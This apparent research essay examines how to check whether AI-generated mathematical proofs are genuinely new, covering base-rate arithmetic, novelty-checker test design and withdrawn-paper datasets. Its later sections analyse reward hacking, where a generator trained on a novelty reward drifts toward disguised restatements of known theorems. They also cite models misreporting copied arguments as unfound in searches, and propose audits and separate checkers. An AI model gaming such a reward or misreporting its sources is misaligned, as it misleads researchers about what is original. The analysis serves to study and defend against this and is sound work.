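Some AI solutions that count as new also rely on existing arguments. Barreto helped obtain the solutions to Problems 205, 401, 728 and 729 with GPT-5.2 Pro, and he stresses that they closely follow earlier human arguments. The Problem 205 solution resembles a rough argument that van Doorn had posted in the site's discussion of the problem. The other three appear to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

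For most of the October results, outsiders can't even make the first check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. OpenAI calls these summaries reasoning traces, a name Leech and colleagues reject.

The prompt may also matter. According to Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, it included the words "even if the problem is 'open,' the intention is that you should resolve it". A remembered proof would satisfy that instruction as well as an original one would, unless the prompt also included an instruction to look for earlier solutions.

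The First Proof project tries to avoid the problem by using questions with unpublished solutions. In its first round, in February 2026, entrants had a week to answer ten of them using their models, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the questions had been open for years before the mathematicians who set them found solutions.

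Porto reports line-by-line copying in the second batch, which shows that withholding the solutions isn't enough. Although the answers weren't online, arguments that could be adapted to give them were.

To catch such copying, the checker has to compare the candidate's proof with the proofs of the nearest published theorems. Shared unusual notation is a useful clue, because two people who find the same argument independently will rarely choose the same letters throughout.

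### How much a clean search should change your mind

Suppose that half of the candidate statements are already known. Take the invented check with a recall of 0.243, and assume that it wrongly matches 5% of new statements to old ones. Out of 1,000 candidates:

- 500 are known, and the check finds nothing for about 379 of them
- 500 are new, and the check finds nothing for 475 of them.

The check therefore returns nothing for 854 candidates, of which 379 (44%) are known. Finding nothing lowers the probability that a statement is known only slightly, from 50% to 44%.

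If the recall is 0.8, the check finds nothing for only 100 of the known statements, so 100 of the 575 unmatched statements (17%) are known.

In general, let b be the share of candidates that are known before the search (the base rate), r the recall, and f the share of new statements that the check wrongly matches. Then

**probability of being known after a clean search = b(1 − r) / (b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f))**

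| Base rate | After a clean search with recall 0.243 | After a clean search with recall 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 44% | 17% |
| 80% | 76% | 46% |

The base rate matters as much as the quality of the search. When 80% of the candidates are known, a result is still about as likely to be known as new after the better check finds nothing. To lower the probability that it is known to 5%, the check would need a recall of nearly 99%.

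Repeating the weak check doesn't help much. Seven clean searches of that quality would together be about as informative as one with a recall of 0.8, but only if each search missed different things. In practice, two engines that both lack a 1966 book will both miss a theorem that appears only there. Consulting a different kind of source, such as a review database or a specialist, is usually a better use of the effort.

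By the same reasoning, Aletheia's 13 correct answers give a base rate of at least 69%, because nine were already known. With so few answers, statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of about 39% to 91%.

Suppose that the whole process, from Aletheia's own search to the comments after publication, detects 80% of known answers and makes no false matches. Nine detections would then suggest about 11 known answers among the 13, so about two of the four "new" ones would be old. The 80% is a guess, but the process must have found at least 69% of the known answers, because it detected nine and there were at most 13.

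### Why easy results are so often old

The base rate of already-known results depends on which statements a program proves. The nine known answers make up only 1.3% of the 700 problems that Aletheia tried, but 69% of the 13 it solved. That gap is large enough to need an explanation, even though there may be more forgotten answers among the problems Aletheia failed to solve.

Models probably succeed most often on problems that somebody has already solved. Suppose a list contains 1,000 open problems and 50 with forgotten answers. If a model solves 1% of the first group and 40% of the second, it will solve 10 open problems and 20 that already have answers. Two thirds of the problems it solves will already have answers, even though fewer than one in 20 problems on the list did.

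Feng and colleagues say that human mathematicians rarely publish results that turn out to be redundant in this way. They think it happens so often with AI solutions to Erdős problems because the solutions are very simple. A person who found one might not consider it worth publishing, or might put it in a remark, as the Bannais did with the answer to Problem 1089. Feng and colleagues find it plausible that people had already discovered all the AI solutions not yet traced to the literature, perhaps as unstated special cases of broader theorems.

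That view fits the cases where someone later found a remark or an exercise. It is hard to test in the other cases, because a search can't find an unpublished discovery. It also matters less if only written results count as known.

For a famous problem, the base rate should be much lower. Erdős's unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows hardly faster than n. He offered $300 for a proof or disproof and later raised the prize to $500, according to The Washington Post (2026). Anyone who had solved it in the eight decades before an OpenAI model did would have had good reason to tell people.

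But the ideas in such a solution can still be old. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians simplify the model's counterexample and trace where its ideas came from. Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid, which corresponds to the number system of numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The model instead used an endless sequence of ever larger number systems.

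Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to build such sequences in the 1960s, and other mathematicians had used them to construct codes and to pack spheres. The step that produces many numbers of absolute value 1 resembles one in a paper by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Alon and colleagues say that using ever larger systems in this problem is a new ingredient. They therefore judge the theorem new and name the earlier ideas on which the argument crucially depends.

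The October release probably contains both well-known problems and specific questions that nobody remembers asking. Leech and colleagues note that it includes apparent proofs for 90 problems on an AI-ranked list of the "top 500" open problems. Somebody would probably have noticed an earlier solution to one of those. Earlier solutions to the forgotten questions are more likely to be missed. A single novelty figure for all 372 families of results would hide that difference.

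### How to word the verdict

Several of the public mistakes came from wording that claimed more than anyone had checked.

| Claim | Problem | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Found solutions to" ten problems | This can mean proving something or looking it up. | "Located published solutions to" ten problems |
| "Open for decades" | Bloom's site may list a problem as open because he doesn't know of a solution. | "Listed as open on Bloom's site on 1 October" |
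| "No progress for at least a decade" | Two more recent papers can contradict it. | "We found no improvement on the 2015 bound" |
| "New" | Nobody has searched everything. | "We found no earlier proof of this statement" |

OpenAI staff made the first two claims in October 2025. Bloom called them "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

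A useful verdict gives enough detail for somebody else to continue the search. Here is an invented example:

> As of 14 November 2026, we had found no earlier proof of Theorem 3 as stated above. A model searched TheoremSearch, Matlas and the open web in English, using six rewordings of the theorem. One of us, who works in a neighbouring field, searched zbMATH Open in English, German and French. We didn't search theses or Russian sources. The closest result we found is a 1987 lemma that applies only to finite sets. Our proof extends its method. One specialist read the proof and didn't know of an earlier one. We can't tell whether the model's training data included a similar proof.

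The exact statement searched for matters because a later reader may find a proof of a slightly different one. Listing the languages and sources searched shows where to look next. It also helps to say who searched, because a specialist might recognise a theorem under another name that a newcomer or a model could miss.

The verdict needs a date because other people may solve the problem after the search. Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026) collected 29 problems that they believed to be open in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, and other researchers solved two of them while the paper was being written. Their wording allowed for this, since they said they had verified "to the best of our knowledge" that no solution existed.

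Naming the closest known result makes the verdict much easier to check. A reader who knows the field can quickly see whether the search covered the right area and whether any extra hypothesis in the older result is a real restriction. "We found nothing similar" may mean that the queries used the wrong vocabulary, because nearly every true theorem resembles other known results.

A probability can be useful too, but only if its assumptions are stated. "About 17% likely to be known" assumes a base rate of 50% and a recall of 0.8, and few people have measured either for their own candidates. If those numbers are guesses, a sentence about the most likely gap in the search is more informative. For a short proof in elementary number theory, that gap may be olympiad problems and old journal exercises.

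### When to ask specialists first

Feng and colleagues had non-specialists reduce the 212 answers to 27, then asked their own specialists to examine those. They consulted outside experts when they were sure an answer was correct but unsure whether it was new.

Asking other mathematicians before an announcement is worthwhile if the proof is short, if it relies mostly on one published theorem, or if the question could belong to a field that none of the searchers knows. It is easy to overlook shortness as a reason to ask, because people are most eager to announce short, elegant proofs, which are also the ones somebody is most likely to have found before.

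The specialist should see the proof as well as the statement. A search for high-dimensional sphere packing bounds could have confirmed that OpenAI's bound was the best so far, but it took Miller to recognise his own argument in the proof. Cainelli and colleagues include separating new ideas from old ones in what Tao calls proof digestion, which means turning a machine's proof into something people understand. They suggest that groups who want to take on a particular result should say so publicly, to avoid unknowingly duplicating work.

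Announcing a result before checking whether it is new makes the check harder. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists considered what to do with it. They wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Until they release it, nobody else can tell which of its ideas are new.

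Asking early carries a risk for the people who are asked. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. Tao fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas, which would leave more prior work in private notes, where no search can reach it. A specialist may well have an unpublished proof of the same theorem and hesitate to say so. A request for help should therefore state who will see the reply and what will happen to the announcement if the specialist proved the theorem first.

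## Testing a novelty checker and using it to select results

To measure how often a checker misses prior results, you need statements that are certainly known, and a single earlier proof is enough to label a statement as known. The false-match rate is the share of new statements that the checker calls known. It is harder to measure because it requires statements that are certainly new, and no document can show that a statement is new.

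### Papers withdrawn as duplicates

When authors withdraw a paper because somebody else had already proved its result, they identify a known statement that nobody else has to label. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected the comments attached to more than 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv, in all subjects, up to September 2024. They used GPT-4 to sort the comments in this data set, WithdrarXiv, into ten reasons for withdrawal, including that the work was not new. That group is presumably the source of the 2.5% that Alexander and colleagues cite, or about 350 papers.

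The "not novel" label is less reliable than most of the others. Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with their own hand labels for 1,620 comments. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.75 for "not novel", compared with an average of 0.96 over all ten labels. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. If precision and recall were both 0.75, a quarter of the papers GPT-4 labelled "not novel" wouldn't belong in that group, and a quarter of the real duplicates would be in other groups.

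Rao and colleagues think GPT-4 confused these papers with ones "subsumed by another publication", a label for papers whose authors have moved the work into another paper. There are 2,843 of those, so mislabelling 3% of them would put about 85 wrong papers into a group of 350.

Porto built a smaller set for AViD. He searched for withdrawn mathematics papers, found about 2,600, and checked their withdrawal comments for 23 text patterns, such as "result was already known". This left 33 candidates, of which AViD could process 26. Another pattern, "subsumed by", can also match a paper that its author withdrew after merging it with another of their own.

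The 26 papers date from 2001 to 2026 and cover 17 areas of mathematics. Only 12 name the earlier work, so for the other 14 a tester can't tell whether a match is the right one. The set is also so small that a checker that recognised 13 of the 26 could have a true recall anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Neither TheoremSearch nor Matlas contained any of the 12 named works, so a tester can't use these papers to test how well AViD retrieves or compares theorems.

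Withdrawn papers also over-represent some fields, and authors willing to admit a duplication. Rao and colleagues report withdrawal rates of 8.0% for differential geometry, 4.7% for combinatorics and 1.3% for machine learning.

For each withdrawn paper, Porto chose two controls from the same area, dated within a year of it. He had to examine 382 papers to find 52 controls. But a control is only a paper that nobody has withdrawn, and it may repeat an older result without anyone having noticed. AViD's one remaining match was on a control whose result, according to Porto, appears in an earlier indexed work. A tester who assumed that all the controls were new would have counted this possibly correct match as false.

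Nobody can rebuild Porto's set from arXiv, because the site removes a paper's LaTeX source when the author withdraws it. He looked up a random sample of 25 duplicates from WithdrarXiv, and none still had its source. The sources for the 26 papers in his set survive only in local copies.

The PDFs offer a way around this. Rao and colleagues traced withdrawn papers back through their earlier versions and released scripts that turn the PDFs into text. The conversion loses the markup that shows where a theorem begins and ends, but people could copy out the main theorems of a few hundred papers by hand.

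The comments would also need cleaning. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes doing this for papers withdrawn over errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out the comments that clearly specified the error. People then removed comments it had picked wrongly, comments that looked like an arXiv template, repeated versions of the same paper, and papers that weren't in English, which left 1,225 cases. The same two steps should work for papers withdrawn as duplicates, except that a novelty test should keep the papers that aren't in English.

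### A test made from rewritten theorems

A designed test can avoid most of these biases because the tester chooses the theorems. The tester starts with known theorems published at different times and in different languages, rewrites each one in several ways, and pairs each theorem with a statement that looks almost the same but isn't covered by it.

In 1952 Gabriel Dirac proved that if a graph has n ≥ 3 vertices and each has at least n/2 neighbours, then some closed route along the edges visits every vertex exactly once. The test items made from this theorem could be:

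| Change | Test item | Correct verdict | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | If each of n ≥ 3 guests knows at least n/2 of the others, they can all sit at a round table between people they know. | Known | Guests are vertices, and edges join people who know each other. |
| Translation into another field | Take a symmetric table of 0s and 1s with n ≥ 3 rows, 0s on the diagonal and at least n/2 ones in each row. The numbers 1 to n fit around a circle so that row i has a 1 in column j whenever i and j are next to each other. | Known | The table records which vertices are neighbours. |
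| Specialization | A graph with ten vertices, each with at least five neighbours, has such a closed route. | Known | Set n = 10. |
| Corollary | If each of n ≥ 2 vertices has at least (n − 1)/2 neighbours, some open route visits every vertex exactly once. | Known | Add a vertex joined to all the others, apply Dirac's theorem, then remove it. |
| Near copy | If each of n ≥ 3 vertices has at least (n − 1)/2 neighbours, some closed route visits every vertex exactly once. | Not known | It is false. Two triangles that share a corner are a counterexample. |

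The last two items weaken Dirac's condition in the same way, but one follows from his theorem and the other is false. A checker that looks only at the condition will get one of them wrong.

The label of a false near copy is certain, since nobody can have proved the statement. But a checker with a good prover might notice that it is false and never compare it with Dirac's theorem. The test therefore also needs true statements that are new, and theorems published after the index ends are a practical source. With an index that ends in 2025, the uniform toroidal version of the Elton–Odell theorem would be a new statement that resembles older ones. The model judge's training data should also end before the theorem appeared.

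Two existing tests have parts that a novelty test could reuse. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, turns the main theorem of a recent paper into a plausible false statement and measures how often language models claim to prove it. A model first reads the paper and discards the theorem and its altered version if there is any sign that earlier work already settles the altered statement. A novelty test could use the same strict rule. But the filter relies on the paper's description of earlier work, so it can't catch a source that the paper's authors missed.

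*TREAT* (2026) rewrites each named theorem into six equivalent forms. It first asks models whether they know the theorem in its standard form, then asks them to name it from the rewritten forms. A novelty test should likewise include the undisguised theorem, because if a checker misses Dirac's theorem even in its standard wording, we can't attribute its failure on the round-table version to the disguise.

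People still need to confirm the labels. For a known item, somebody writes out the derivation from the source and a second mathematician reads it, or Lean checks it. Alexander and colleagues similarly checked their 111 search queries by having a language model confirm that each target theorem was in the collection and matched the query, and then having a second mathematician review every pair. For a new item, a specialist should look for an earlier source without knowing which label the tester expects.

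It is fine for the original theorems to be in a model's training data, because known theorems usually are, but the rewritten items and their labels should stay out. That requires writing new items, keeping most of them private, and using models under terms that forbid training on the queries. If the checker can search the web, publishing the whole test would also let it find the answers.

The results should show recall separately by the age of the source, its language and the type of disguise, because an average can hide the fact that a checker finds every modern English theorem and no old German ones. Measuring a recall of about 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 62 theorems per group. Three age groups, three languages and three disguises make 27 combinations, which would take nearly 1,700 items. Reporting recall by age, language and disguise one at a time takes only about 190.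 Six versions of one theorem provide less evidence than six separate theorems, since a checker that lacks the source will miss all six versions.

A checker must get all of 59 new statements right before the tester can be 95% confident that its false-match rate is below 5%, and all of 299 for the same confidence that the rate is below 1%.

### Open problems and model cutoff dates

The label "new" is no longer correct once somebody publishes a proof, and later models may train on that proof. Adamczewski and Bloom faced this problem in FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures that Bloom picked from the 652 problems open on his site in August 2026. The set tests whether models can solve open problems, but its rules about dates would also suit a test of novelty checkers.

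Bloom chose problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Most have received much attention in recent decades, so a forgotten solution is much less likely than for a typical problem on the site. The model has to prove or disprove a fixed Lean statement, and a program rejects proofs of similar but different statements. During the attempt, the model has no internet access but can search an offline copy of 476,000 arXiv papers, none later than 2022.

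A model whose knowledge cutoff (the end of its training text) is before August 2026 can't have learned any later proof. For later models, Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping every conjecture solved before the cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's list accompanying the benchmark. The latest cutoff among the models tested was June 2026, before any of those solutions, so Epoch AI didn't have to drop any conjectures. If a model had been trained on all 17 solutions, 51 conjectures would remain for the comparison.

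The solved conjectures could also test a novelty checker. The correct verdict on each solved statement is "new" with an index frozen in August 2026 and "known" with an index that includes the solution. Because the statement is worded the same way in both tests, the checker can't get both verdicts right from the wording alone. However, seventeen statements are too few for a precise score, and famous conjectures are easier to look up than ordinary ones.

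Multiple solutions to the same problem are useful for testing a program that compares proofs. GPT-6 Astra disproved Problem 74 six times, and Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments. They think the model's two disproofs of Problem 1 are essentially the same. Once experts have looked more closely, the program should be able to sort the disproofs into the same groups as the experts do.

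Cutoff dates don't help with an old, forgotten solution, which may have been in the training data. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, points out that outsiders can't search the training data of the major commercial models. Even if they could, they might miss a result stated in another formulation or language. He wants developers to publish searchable training data, as IBM has done for its Granite models. He also suggests comparing how well models answer questions about older and newly derived knowledge. If the two sets of questions are equally difficult, a large drop on the newer ones would suggest that the models were remembering the older answers.

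### Plagiarism in AI-generated research proposals

The most thorough test of this kind of detection comes from machine learning. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that 50 research documents written by language models were plagiarized and to look for the sources. Gupta and Pruthi had generated 36 of the documents as new proposals, and the other 14 were examples that two other teams had presented to demonstrate their systems.

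The experts judged that 18 of the 50 documents (36%) copied a whole method or borrowed much of it from two or three papers without credit. The people who wrote the source papers confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of all documents), but some of those whose work was involved in the other cases couldn't be reached. The experts rated only two documents as completely original. Because the sample is small, the confidence interval for the 24% figure is wide, from about 13% to 38%.

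The instruction to look for plagiarism seems to matter. In an earlier study, experts had rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human-written ones, but one of that study's examples followed a published paper step by step under new names, with "resonance graph" standing for "weighted adjacency matrix". The instruction can also lead experts to see copying that isn't there. In four cases, the source authors lowered an expert's score by at least two points out of five.

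Gupta and Pruthi then tested automatic detectors on proposals that GPT-4o had deliberately copied from 480 papers and reworded.

| What the detector could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search of Semantic Scholar, a catalogue of papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

GPT-4o's score of 32.7% may be inflated because GPT-4o had written the copies. OpenScholar, a literature search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals they were tested on. With so few proposals, their true detection rates could still be as high as about 8%.

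When given the source, each model recognised nearly nine in ten copies, so most of the missed copies were due to the search. Dividing the second row by the first suggests that the search found the source about 58% of the time for Claude and 77% for GPT-4o. Gupta and Pruthi had originally retrieved the papers through Semantic Scholar, so gaps in its coverage probably don't explain the failed searches. Both models are from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

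All the proposals in this test were copies, so the percentages measure recall and give no false-match rate.

The 24% figure can't be carried over to theorems. People may disagree about whether a research proposal that borrows half of its method has borrowed too much, but whether one theorem implies another is a more definite question. The finding that more prior work is missed in the search than in judging the search results is more likely to carry over, since old and disguised theorems should be at least as hard to find as recent machine-learning papers.

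### What happens when only "new" results survive

A checker can filter a generator's output so that people see only the statements that pass. It can also supply a reward for training the generator to produce more statements like those that passed. Both uses make the checker's errors more important.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 statements, of which 100 are new, and the checker catches 90% of the known statements (its recall) and mistakes 5% of the new ones for known (its false-match rate). It lets through 90 of the 900 known statements and 95 of the new ones, so about 49% of what passes is known.

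Suppose the checker catches 95% of plain restatements but only 45% of disguised ones. If 10% of the known statements are disguised, its recall is 90%. If training with the checker as a reward raises that share to 70%, recall falls to 60% even though the checker hasn't changed.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain known statements (5% pass) | 810 | 270 |
| Disguised known statements (55% pass) | 90 | 630 |
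| Known statements that pass | 90 | 360 |
| New statements that pass | 95 | 95 |
| Share of passing statements that are known | 49% | 79% |

The training raises the pass rate from 18.5% to 45.5%, but the number of new statements is still 95, so judging the training by its pass rate alone would be misleading.

This shift is likely because disguised restatements can score higher on average than attempts at new theorems. If each statement that passes scores one point, a disguised restatement averages 0.55 points. Suppose an attempt at a new theorem succeeds one time in ten and otherwise produces a plain known statement. It then averages 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14 points, about a quarter as much. Training reinforces whatever scores higher, so the generator can drift towards disguises without anyone asking for them.

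A filter has a milder version of the same problem, because people choose to show results that look new and good, and a disguised copy of good work looks that way too. In Gupta and Pruthi's study, the source authors confirmed heavy borrowing in 5 of the 14 showcased documents and 7 of the 36 fresh proposals, though the difference could easily be chance. The search-based check in the proposal generator had removed only about 1% of the proposals.

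A novelty reward also favors statements that nobody has published because nobody would want them, such as an inequality with arbitrary constants. So the reward must include some measure of how interesting a statement is.

### How false matches push the other way

A generator loses reward when the checker mistakes a new statement for a known one, and these false matches are probably concentrated around classical theorems. Suppose 10 of 100 new statements closely resemble a classical theorem, and the checker wrongly rejects 4 of those 10 but only 1 of the other 90. The overall false-match rate is 5%, but a new statement passes 60% of the time if it closely resembles a classical theorem and about 99% of the time otherwise.

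Training would then teach the generator to avoid statements close to classical theorems, including new results obtained by changing a hypothesis, such as the uniform toroidal theorem. As the generator produced fewer of these new results, the measured false-match rate would improve. If it stopped producing them altogether, the rate would fall from 5% to about 1%, because the checker would no longer receive most of the statements it gets wrong.

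Using a novelty checker to select results would favour theorems stated in unfamiliar language, whether they are old or new. Both of the checker's errors have this effect, since it accepts old theorems when their language is unfamiliar and rejects new ones when it is familiar.

No published experiment seems to have measured either effect in mathematics. The closest work uses novelty to filter conjectures. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* uses `exact?` to screen new conjectures against Mathlib and the system's own earlier output. Onda and colleagues used reinforcement learning, but to make a model better at proving the conjectures LeanConjecturer generated. Neither experiment trains a generator on a novelty reward and then has people check whether it produces disguised versions of known results more often.

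Researchers could test this with a fairly simple experiment, training one group of generators with a novelty reward and another without it. After each round, experts who didn't know which group a statement came from would search for earlier sources. If the reward causes the problem, the share of disguised restatements should rise faster in the first group. Until someone runs this experiment, the 79% only illustrates how the effect could work.

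### Separate checkers, audits and delayed credit

The simplest safeguard is to use one checker for the reward and another for the final verdict. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) uses a separate reviewing agent that can search for papers, read them and follow their citations. The agent labels each conjecture as new, already done or impossible to assess, and scores how interesting it is. The "impossible to assess" label is useful if it earns no reward, because the system is then not rewarded for producing statements too obscure to check.

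Suppose each checker has a recall of 0.6 on the shifted output and a false-match rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. If a statement must pass both checkers, 144 known statements and about 90 new ones get through, so 62% of what passes is known, down from 79% with one checker. If both search the same index with the same model, the improvement could be close to zero.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), when a model finds a counterexample, a new instance of the same model rates the counterexample's novelty, from a standard example that any specialist would try to a genuinely novel construction. The new instance hasn't seen the earlier conversation, but it has the same training, which is a weakness of having a model review its own work. Mossel describes how this kind of review can mislead people. A model reproduces a known argument and then reports that it couldn't find the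 result by searching, so the user declares it new.

The second checker must also stay out of the reward. Once its verdicts affect training, the generator can learn its blind spots too.

Expert audits of random samples are more reliable, because experts can look for a statement in sources that neither checker searches. If experts examined 50 of the 455 statements that passed after training and caught every known one, they should find about 40. The margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, easily small enough to show that something had gone wrong. The sample has to be random, because people who choose what to audit tend to pick the most exciting results. The experts should also be told to look for a source, as in Gupta and Pruthi's study, because a general request to rate novelty may not prompt a search.

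Auditing rejected statements is much less efficient. In the same example, only 5 of the 545 statements the checker rejects are new, so a random sample of 50 would miss all 5 about six times in ten. It is better to examine rejected statements that resemble a classical theorem, or to add recent theorems confirmed to be new to the checker's input and count how many it rejects.

Delaying credit for a result gives people time to find an earlier source. That took hours for Erdős Problem 333, but Problem 935 counted as a new result for up to two months after Aletheia solved it. Waiting several months before counting a result towards a public total or a prize would be sensible. Delayed credit works badly as a training reward, because a generator produces thousands of statements in the time it takes people to check one. It also helps only if somebody looks for a source, so a dull statement could be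 credited as new because nobody read it.

For a training reward, limited expert time is probably best used for regular random audits, after a separate checker has caught the easy cases. Delays are better suited to announcements than to training rewards.

Mossel also proposes a longer embargo between when scientists deposit their work and when the public can read it. He argues that this would give developers less opportunity to train models on new work and let those models repeat it without credit. But it would make novelty checks worse, because searches couldn't find a paper during its embargo.
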